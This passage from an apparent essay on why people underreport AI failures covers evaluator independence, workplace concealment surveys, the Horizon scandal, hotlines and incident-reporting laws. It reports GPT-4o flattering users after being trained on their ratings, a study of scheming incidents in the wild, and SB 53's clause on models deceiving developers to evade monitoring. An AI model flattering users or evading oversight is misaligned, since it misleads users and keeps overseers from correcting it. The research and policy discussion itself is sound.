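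CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI decides who joins its network of testers and which of them get work. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal a flaw to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before the company fixes it. Longpre and colleagues accept a delay for the same reason, usually of 90 days. A fixed period lets researchers know when they can publish, even if the company would prefer that they didn't.

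### Evaluators who rely on a company's cooperation

Some evaluations require more access than an account provides. To judge how a company uses AI internally, an evaluator has to see unreleased models and private records, and the company decides whether to share them.

METR, the non-profit that examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, has described how relying on companies for access affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other private information. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own private information, and any of them could have left the project early without METR telling the public.

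METR says it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

This is unusually direct evidence, because people who depend on an organisation rarely publish a list of the ways they went easy on it. It is consistent with a higher reporting threshold, since METR left out weaker and less important criticisms. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator with no such ties might also have cut some of these claims for lack of proof. The silent exit could have hidden more, because if a company had seen bad results and left, readers would not have known that it had taken part.

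METR has nevertheless published criticism of companies it depends on. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another section for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

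Anthropic then gave METR more access and gave up some control. Under terms announced on 15 October, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. That could matter a lot to employees who remember that one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed that month had been its technical contact for METR.

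Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. The second condition is harder to meet, because an evaluator such as METR can't do this kind of work without access that Anthropic grants. Anthropic compares the arrangement to government inspectors working inside large banks, but the arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't send away an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

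On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up affects how much time there is to make new models safe, though it is not a failure in itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

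The disagreement was partly about wording. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public report could not have made that calculation because the figures behind it were private.

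The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is much harder for outsiders to check. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, since competitors could learn from the details of how Anthropic sped up its research. METR used its right to disclose the redactions, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

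METR's criticism is good evidence that depending on a company doesn't always silence an evaluator. Three advantages that a graduate student with one account lacks may have made it easier for METR to speak. Anthropic had just promised publicly not to block METR's findings, so cutting off access in response would have damaged the company's reputation. METR also works with other AI companies, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. And an evaluator known for hiding bad news would soon be of little use to anyone, including the companies that want its approval to be credible.

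Although METR was free to criticise, it could not publish most of its best evidence. Readers can learn what it concluded and roughly what kinds of evidence it saw, but they have to trust its judgement about what the evidence meant. Confidentiality restricted facts more than opinions, as it did with the open letter from AI employees.

### Why consumers say so little

Most consumers have less to lose than a client or a professional tester, so their silence must also have other explanations. A person who doesn't report a bad answer may be afraid, think reporting isn't worth the effort, have decided to leave, or be attached to the chatbot. The company receives no report in any of these cases, but the reason affects how the person behaves afterwards and which changes might have led them to report the problem.

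| Reason for silence | What the person does next | What might produce a report |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing the account or revealing what they typed | Keeps using it, perhaps more carefully | A way to report without being identified |
| Too little to gain from the effort | Carries on as before | A quicker form |
| Decision to leave | Stops using it | A question when they close the account |
| Attachment to the chatbot | Keeps using it and makes excuses for it | Someone else pointing out the harm |

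Of the four reasons, only fear and attachment clearly involve dependence. No study appears to have separated all four among chatbot users, so nobody can say how much of consumers' underreporting is due to dependence.

Many people seem to react to bad answers by telling the chatbot instead of the company. Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback Is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for reactions such as corrections and thanks in a large public collection of chats. They found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the conversations they checked by hand, though that figure includes praise as well as complaints. Typing "no, that's wrong" takes little effort and gets an immediate response, but someone who could repair the model will see it only if the company searches its logs for such remarks.

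Other users complain in public. *Scheming in the wild* drew on more than 183,000 conversations and screenshots that people had posted on X, and identified 698 incidents in six months. These users were apparently not afraid to show what they had typed. An earlier complaint on X about Replit's coding agent attracted so much attention that the company had to update the agent. A public post that spreads can therefore be more likely to get results than a feedback button.

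Attachment is easiest to see among users of *companion chatbots*, which play the role of a friend or partner. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues, in *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), analysed 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for users of one such chatbot, Replika. Some users had developed an emotional dependence on it that resembled an unhealthy human relationship. They felt that Replika had needs and emotions, and that they had a duty to look after it.

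Someone who feels responsible for a chatbot may see complaining as a betrayal, or worry that the company will respond by changing the chatbot's personality. In the decision rule, the relationship becomes part of W, and no rival service can replace it. Anonymous reporting would not help much, because the person fears harm to the chatbot rather than retaliation from the company. This is an inference from how users described their feelings. The study did not measure whether attached users reported fewer faults, and people who describe harm on a public forum are not silent about everything.

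Users may also leave a failure unreported because they like it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became *sycophantic*: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged some users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thought this signal might have weakened the others that had limited flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Before the launch, a small trial had suggested users liked the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because the other results looked good.

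Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs for a weak business idea. If it praises the idea, 40 press thumbs up and 10 thumbs down (80% approval). If it points out the flaws, 25 press thumbs up and 15 thumbs down (63%). Training the chatbot on these ratings will make it give the harmful answer, praise, more often. The 10 people who disliked the praise may be the only ones who noticed the problem, but the 40 positive ratings outweigh theirs.

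Many of the other users probably saw nothing wrong with the flattery, so fear doesn't explain why they didn't complain, and dependence may not have to either. The expert testers noticed something and said so, but OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of people who had less reason to look for a fault.

Some of GPT-4o's users were strongly attached to it. When OpenAI replaced it with a newer model in August 2025, they protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Hirschman would have predicted these complaints, because the users could not find a substitute. But they were complaining about losing the model, so a company that only counted complaints could have concluded that GPT-4o had been safer than it was.

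## When people blame themselves or fear being blamed

Many of the people GPT-4o flattered didn't realise anything was wrong. Other users know a task went wrong but don't report it because they think they made the mistake, or because a report would reveal something they shouldn't have done.

An accountant who finds a wrong total in a spreadsheet made with AI may assume that their own badly worded request caused it. They don't report the failure because they don't recognize it as the AI's, so they aren't silent in the strict sense of knowingly withholding it. A colleague who knows that the AI invented the total may knowingly stay silent because they used a chatbot that their employer bans. Announcing that the software has a fault might prompt the accountant to report the error, but it would tell the colleague nothing new.

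Under the decision rule, the colleague's rule-breaking can make a large difference. Suppose a report has a 20% chance of getting the fault fixed, losing the job would be a loss of 40 units, and the effort of reporting is a loss of 1 unit. An employee who followed the rules might see a 2% chance of being fired for reporting, and would report if a fix was worth more than 9 units. The colleague, who would have to admit using the banned chatbot, might put the chance at 30%, and would report only if a fix was worth more than 65 units. A promise not to retaliate would not help the colleague much, because an employer could keep it and still punish the use of the chatbot.

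Errors that people catch in time are especially easy to hide. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical employee who uses a public AI tool to draft a sensitive message about someone's performance. The tool invents a detail of company policy. She notices, rewrites the message and tells no one. Nobody has been harmed, so a report would mainly draw attention to her use of the tool.

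### What workers admit about hidden AI use

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 32,000 of them were working. The consulting firm KPMG helped pay for the survey, which a University of Melbourne team ran independently.

Among employees who used AI at work, 57% admitted hiding it, either by presenting AI-generated content as their own or by avoiding revealing that they had used AI. The researchers asked "At your work, how often have you…" and listed various kinds of behaviour, including these:

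| Behaviour | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made mistakes in their work due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The widely quoted finding that 56% of employees have made mistakes because of AI includes the 25% who said this happened rarely. The figure may also leave out people who blame themselves. An accountant who thinks their own badly worded request caused the AI's wrong total could truthfully answer "never" to a question about mistakes due to AI.

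The figures also don't show how many people hid their mistakes. Since 57% of these employees had hidden AI use and 56% had made a mistake with AI, between 13% and 56% must have done both. But some of them may have hidden their use of AI on one task and made the mistake on another, and the list had no item on whether they had told anyone about a mistake.

Employees were most likely to report misusing AI, such as by uploading company information, when their organisation banned generative AI. 67% of them did so, compared with 56% of employees whose organisation had a policy guiding its use and 33% of those with no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may not work, but some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already misusing AI, so the figures can't show what effect bans have. Either way, many employees at organisations with bans have their own misuse to hide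 if an AI tool goes wrong.

People can also have reason to hide AI use even when it breaks no rules. UNLEASH reports that some fear it will make them look lazy or replaceable. It cites a Microsoft survey in which 52% of AI users were reluctant to admit using AI for important tasks. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may understate behaviour that looks bad, even in an anonymous survey like theirs.

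### Is concealment falling?

American workers seem to be hiding their AI use less than they did. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from a survey of 2,037 working adults for WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software.

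One explanation is that using AI has become so ordinary that people see less reason to hide it. Someone whose colleagues all draft their emails with AI may no longer think of doing the same as passing off AI's work as their own. WalkMe's own interpretation is that workers are becoming "more comfortable".

Another possibility is that people are using AI less. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on an earlier WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. It found that 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. People who do a task by hand have no AI use to conceal, though someone who bypassed a tool once in a month may still use it regularly.

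Workers who stop hiding their AI use may still not report its errors, such as a wrong figure that nearly reached a client. Only 24.6% of the American workers said AI worked on the first try, so they were still seeing plenty of poor results.

Younger workers may have more reason to keep such errors quiet. In the same survey, 45% of Generation Z admitted pretending to be more skilled with AI than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers. Among Generation Z workers, 31% said that overstating their skills had caused a real problem at work, such as a mistake or a missed deadline, compared with 7% of boomers. Reporting an AI failure invites questions about how the person used the tool, which are awkward for anyone who has exaggerated their skills.

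### Feeling unsafe is not the same as staying silent

The AI company Writer asked more directly about reporting. For *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), Writer and the research agency Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 senior executives at companies with at least 100 staff between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. All the employees used generative AI at work, and none had technical jobs.

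According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of the employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten didn't feel safe telling anyone inside the company about harmful or unethical behaviour by AI because they feared retaliation. Yet 90% of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

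These figures don't show how many reports Writer's respondents withheld. Of 1,200 employees, about 336 had seen a dangerous output and about 360 felt unsafe reporting one. If seeing such an output had no connection with feeling unsafe, about 100 employees would be in both groups, but the actual overlap could be anywhere from zero to 336. Some of those who felt unsafe may have reported the problem anyway, and some who felt safe may have fixed it themselves without reporting it. To count missing reports, a survey would have to ask people about the last dangerous output they saw and whom they told.

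The gap between executives and employees is also smaller than it looks. If 30% of employees feel unsafe, an executive who says that employees are comfortable could be right about most of them, but may see no need to find out about the rest.

According to Writer's announcement of its survey results, 60% of executives said they planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, and 77% said those who refuse to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. An employee who keeps reporting AI errors could therefore fear being mistaken for someone who resists the technology.

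Some employees also had rule-breaking to hide. HRreview reports that 16% used AI systems their employer had explicitly banned, and Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% had put proprietary information into public AI tools. Writer counts both using unapproved tools and putting company information into public ones as "sabotage". Employees whose managers share that view would be even less likely to mention a fault in an unapproved tool.

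Writer markets its AI platform as giving companies more control, so it benefits when unapproved tools look dangerous. It also gives two different lists of the countries it surveyed. The results are useful evidence that some employees are afraid, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Professionals who answer for the result

Doctors, nurses and lawyers have more to fear from admitting an AI error, because they are personally responsible for their work. A radiologist who accepted a wrong AI reading of a scan can't report the software's mistake without also reporting their own.

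A clinician who catches an AI error before acting on it has less to fear from reporting it, and may even look good for spotting it, but may see no point in filling in a form about something that did no harm. Hospitals could therefore miss these harmless errors as well as the harmful ones that clinicians are afraid to report. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have measured how often clinicians correct an AI error without telling anyone. Such cases would be hard to count because a corrected record looks like any other.

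In Mata v. Avianca (2023), two lawyers made a professional error worse by failing to admit it. They submitted a brief to a federal court in New York that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and they continued to stand by the cases after the other side and the judge questioned whether they existed. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had come clean earlier. The case can't show how common such concealment is, because a lawyer who quietly removes an invented citation before filing doesn't appear in court records.

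### The Post Office and Horizon

The best documented case of people taking the blame for a computer's errors involved Horizon, a non-AI accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. The Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Self-employed postmasters ran most branches. They depended on a Post Office contract for their business and often lived above the shop.

Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have. If it showed £10,000 and the postmaster could find only £8,000, the branch had a £2,000 shortfall. A software fault, a miscounted bundle of notes or theft by an assistant could each produce that shortfall, and the postmaster had no easy way to tell which had caused it.

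The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that faults in Horizon sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the system was installed that it could do this. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that it could make errors. Yet the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate, and held postmasters liable under their contracts for the shortfalls it showed.

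About 1,000 people were convicted of crimes in cases that relied on Horizon's data, and the Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters. By June 2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and the inquiry expected more. Those eligible range from people who lost tens of pounds to people who went to prison.

Many postmasters covered the shortfalls themselves, using savings and inheritances, borrowing from relatives, remortgaging their homes or selling jewellery. Paying could seem safer than disputing the shortfall. If disputing a £500 shortfall carried a 10% chance of losing a £50,000 business, the expected loss was £5,000. But once the postmaster had paid, the accounts balanced and the fault was harder to see. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back usually had to accept liability for the shortfall.

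Postmasters who had done nothing wrong but could neither explain nor repay a shortfall sometimes declared that their accounts balanced when they didn't, which is false accounting. After that, they couldn't report the fault without admitting an offence. Williams thinks many people charged with theft and false accounting were probably advised to plead guilty to false accounting, since it usually brought a lighter sentence. Their guilty pleas would have made a software fault look even more like dishonesty.

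### Why so many thought they were alone

Martin Griffiths ran a Post Office branch in Ellesmere Port, in north-west England, and had trouble balancing its accounts from about 2009. His family say that the helpdesk made him feel he was the only one with this problem. Williams notes that many postmasters made the same complaint. When Griffiths's sister told him that others had unexplained shortfalls too, he was so depressed that he would not respond. His parents gave all their savings, about £62,000, towards the repayments. He took his own life in 2013.

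The inquiry did not test the details of individual accounts like this one, but a false belief that nobody else has a problem can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. For example, a postmaster might think there is a 10% chance that the software is faulty, and expect 30% of branches to have unexplained shortfalls if it is, compared with 5% from ordinary mistakes if it isn't. If the postmaster rings another branch at random and hears about the same problem, the estimated chance of a fault should rise from 10% to 40%. A second such call should raise it to 80%. But if helpdesk staff instead say that they have checked ten branches and none has the problem, a postmaster who believes them should lower the estimate from 10% to about 0.5%.

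Some postmasters did complain about false data from Horizon, starting almost as soon as the system arrived. Jacqueline McDonald, who ran a village branch in Oxfordshire, called the helpdesk 256 times about transactions and balancing before an audit led to her suspension. She says she got no meaningful help. She pleaded guilty to false accounting and theft and went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

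The Post Office received the calls but kept blaming individual postmasters for shortfalls. The postmasters made more progress once they found one another. They formed a campaign group in 2009, and about 555 people later joined a lawsuit against the Post Office. In 2019 a judge accepted their main arguments.

Many postmasters still deal with shortfalls on their own. In YouGov's *Horizon Inquiry* (2024), a survey for the inquiry, 69% of 1,015 serving postmasters had experienced an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020. Of those, 74% said they typically used the branch's money or resolved it themselves. In further YouGov evidence published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), one postmaster wrote that they put in their own money at the first shortfall and were later suspended.

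Only 16% of the postmasters YouGov invited took part, and those with problems may have been more likely to answer. But even if nobody else had seen a discrepancy, the 700 or so who reported one would be 11% of everyone invited. An unexplained discrepancy isn't always a software fault, and investigating it can reveal a genuine mistake. The Post Office was still trying to replace Horizon in June 2026, when it delayed signing the contract for a new system, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026).

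### Which of these conditions exist with AI

Horizon's faults stayed hidden partly because postmasters were liable for what the software produced, were cut off from others with the same problem, and could not see the underlying records, which Fujitsu held.

People who use AI at work are often responsible for its output too. When lawyers filed fake citations from ChatGPT, the court fined them, not OpenAI. AI companies disclaim responsibility for accuracy in their terms, and the makers of hospital software have long relied on clinicians to catch its mistakes. But few AI users have to repay money when a system shows a shortfall, so most have less to lose than the postmasters did.

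AI companies also admit that their products make mistakes, whereas the Post Office denied it, so AI users should find it easier to blame the software. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg that people are much less forgiving of AI's errors than of human ones. If so, AI users will be less likely than postmasters to wrongly blame themselves. But warnings to check the output also make users look careless when they miss an error because they didn't check, and 66% of the employees in the Melbourne survey had at some point relied on AI output without evaluating it. AI users may therefore leave more errors unreported because they fear being blamed than because they wrongly blame themselves.

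Some AI users are more isolated than others. Users of a popular chatbot can search for similar complaints online, which a postmaster in 2001 could hardly do. Staff who use a specialised system at a single company have fewer people to ask. AI can also make work more solitary. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees at least sometimes used AI instead of involving other people. Even a helpful colleague may mislead someone who got a wrong answer, because the chatbot may answer correctly when the colleague tries the same question. The first person may then conclude that the problem was how they asked.

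Chatbot users usually have better access to records than postmasters did, because they can save their own conversations. But they can't see other people's conversations or check whether the company changed the model between two answers. At work, the employer may hold the logs, and a log that proves the AI made an error may also prove that the employee gave it confidential data.

The closest parallels to Horizon are probably AI systems that keep the records a company uses to judge people's work. If such a system wrongly records that a driver missed ten deliveries, the driver may lose pay, may not know whether other drivers have the same problem, and may have to ask the company for the data needed to prove the record wrong.

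## What reporting channels receive, record and pass on

A driver who disputes the company's record of missed deliveries has to find someone to take the complaint. The complaint may never reach the company, or the company may fail to record it, or record it and tell nobody outside. Fear explains some of these losses much better than others. A disconnected phone line, for example, blocks reports whether or not the callers are afraid.

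### Testing company hotlines

American law requires listed companies to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting, and most large companies run a hotline that also takes other complaints. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested how well these hotlines work by sending nearly 250 large companies four inquiries each, about a possible bribe, held-back invoices, harassment and discrimination.

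A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting. An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), lists 12 kinds, including disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and web links that led to the wrong page. The true share may be higher, because 19 companies put their contact details behind a staff login and could not be tested.

Some of the obstacles also removed the anonymity the companies had promised. One supposedly anonymous address accepted only emails from company accounts. At another firm, the employee who answered told the caller it was a wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an anonymous report. Another 13% of companies openly discouraged anonymous reports, and companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

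Losing anonymity can matter more than losing time. Suppose the annotator with no other job available thinks there is a 2% chance of being fired for an anonymous report. With the other values unchanged, they will report any fault worth more than 9 units to fix. If they learn that the hotline displays callers' phone numbers, and so raise their estimate of the risk to 10%, the threshold returns to 25 units.

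Companies did better at replying, with more than 90% responding within two weeks. This is evidence against the common suspicion that hotlines exist only for show, but the replies weren't necessarily good. The bribery inquiry concerned a city councillor who had asked to use the company's car park for his child's school and who could influence future zoning decisions related to the company. Most companies wanted more details first, and the 46 that answered outright split about evenly between yes and no.

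A company can also answer its hotline but fail to investigate the reports properly. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that before 2014 nobody there adequately investigated the more than 100 fraud allegations the hotline received each year. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought a proper investigation of the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

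Soltes had no job to lose and asked for guidance instead of accusing anyone, so the test shows only what happens to a report after someone has dared to send it. The companies were larger than average, and smaller ones may have worse hotlines. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on AI companies' hotlines and feedback forms.

### Two complaints about AI hiring in New York

Since July 2023, employers in New York City that use automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), a spokesperson said the department had received no complaints, and by June 2025 it had received two.

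The New York State Comptroller audited the department's first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025. Auditors posing as complainants called 311, the city's general helpline. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. An applicant who still hoped for a job there would have had good reason to drop the complaint. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about AI hiring, and the department's website did not explain how to file one.

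But misrouting can't explain most of the shortage. Even if three quarters of real complaints had also been misrouted, the two recorded complaints would represent only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers.

More likely, applicants did not know there was anything to complain about. The audit found that they were often unaware that AI had screened them, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter that also covered the hiring law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers as a job seeker would and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

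These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have emailed their notices. The law also lets employers judge whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply, so when outsiders and most applicants find no notice, they can't tell whether the employer should have posted one.

Employers also have a reason to keep applicants uninformed. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, but a published audit that shows bias could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

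Fear of complaining can affect only applicants who know or suspect that AI screened them. If 10,000 people apply for jobs and 3% see a notice about the screening, at most 300 learn enough from it to be afraid. Some of those 300 may keep quiet because they want to apply to the same employer again, but the number of complaints can't show how many.

New notice laws could help show whether people don't complain because they don't know AI was used or because they are afraid. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois has required employers to tell employees about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, although the state had postponed its detailed rules as of June. Connecticut will require notices to applicants and employees from October 2027. If complaints rise sharply once people receive notices, ignorance was probably holding many of them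 back, but if complaints stay rare, fear, a belief that complaining is futile, or an absence of problems would become more likely explanations.

The New York department also missed problems it could have found without anyone reporting them. It reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Fear of reporting can't explain that gap, because both groups read public documents. The review covered only companies that had published something, so it couldn't find employers that used AI tools and published nothing.

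The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why it received so few complaints and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But an agency that relies on complaints to find violations will see little evidence of them if complaints don't reach it.

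### How much harm hospital staff report

A channel's *capture rate* is the share of real events that it records. To measure it, researchers need another way to find the events. They have one in hospitals, because doctors and nurses keep notes on every patient whether or not anyone files an incident report. An outside reviewer can look for harm in the notes, then check how much of it appears in the hospital's reporting system.

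*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), compared harm found in patients' records with what hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured. Reviewers studied the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Physicians identified 302 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not always through a mistake. Hospitals answered questions about 293 of these cases, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%.

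HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, traced 299 cases of harm among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. It found a much higher capture rate than the earlier study, but the two studies counted different things.

| | 2012 study | 2025 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
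| Unclear | None | 16% |
| What counted as capture | An incident reporting system | An incident reporting or other surveillance system |

In the follow-up, record reviews flagged 54% of the captured cases and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Neither method needs staff to speak up, so hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it.

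In the 2012 study, hospital administrators said that staff probably had not seen 62% of the cases as something to report. Staff may have thought that nobody had made an error or that the harm was a normal side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. If fear kept staff from reporting, it most likely did so in that 25%, although the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would file the report.

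TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the hospitals' reasons for the missed cases, collected in the follow-up. Staff did not consider 46% of them to be harm, and could not separate another 20% from the patient's underlying illness. Hospitals said 8% of the missed cases were ones their systems should have captured. If fear had caused all of those, it would account for about 4% of all the cases in the study.

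The effect of fear could be larger than these figures show, because the explanations came from hospitals years after the events, not from the nurses and doctors who hadn't filed reports. An administrator may not know that staff are afraid, and a frightened nurse may find it easier to say that a case did not seem reportable.

Two other findings do suggest that recognition mattered more than fear. Staff reported every patient fall in the 2012 sample but only one of 17 cases of harm from catheters. A fall can get a nurse into trouble too, but hospitals had trained their staff to report falls. The systems captured only two of the 18 cases that ended in death or permanent disability, about the same share as for all cases. If staff had recognised all the harm and kept quiet about the lesser cases, they would probably have reported the worst ones more often. But a death can also bring more blame,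 and 18 cases are too few to settle the question.

The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, similarly says that when staff don't report harm, it is "far more often" because they don't see it or don't recognise it as reportable than because they fear the consequences or think reporting is pointless.

AI could make harm harder to recognise. If a program fails to warn of sepsis and the patient gets worse, the decline looks like the disease, and the nurse may never know there should have been an alarm. The incident system would then have no record of the fault, even in a hospital where nobody was afraid to report problems.

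### What hospitals pass on

An organisation can record a report without passing it on to an outside body. Of the 94 cases of harm that hospitals captured in the follow-up, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 externally. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

State authorities received a report of only one of the eight cases that hospitals should have reported to them. The other seven included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm. The inspector general thinks confusion over the rules probably contributed to the underreporting. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. Another hospital could not say whether it had reported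 a death.

The hospitals already had the information, so fear among nurses can't explain these losses. A hospital may have its own reasons to withhold information, such as protecting its reputation or income, but the study did not test them.

What the hospital does with reports also affects whether staff think reporting is worthwhile. In the 2012 study, 28 of the 40 captured cases led to an investigation and five to a change in policy or practice. A nurse who knew those figures would expect a report to have about a one in eight chance of changing policy or practice. That low value of p could discourage the next report even if the hospital never punished anyone for reporting.

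### What the law requires AI companies to report

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, or soon will.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that provides the system; an organisation using it must alert the provider and the authorities | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure |
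| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computationally demanding ones | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU Act counts an incident as serious only if an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, managing workers and medicine, but the EU has postponed its requirements for them until December 2027 at the earliest.

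California's definition is narrower. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths, actually leads to harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

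SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's law builds on California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Most of the failures that dependent people described in earlier sections would fall outside these laws. The sepsis alert that Adam Hart refused to follow caused no injury because Hart and a physician intervened. An AI model that invents figures in accounting software is not a high-risk system under the EU Act, and it usually doesn't threaten anyone's life. California's law would not cover an annotator's complaint about visible faces or a wrong delivery record that costs a driver a day's pay. The EU Act might cover the driver's case once its high-risk rules apply, but only if the error was serious enough to breach the driver's fundamental rights.

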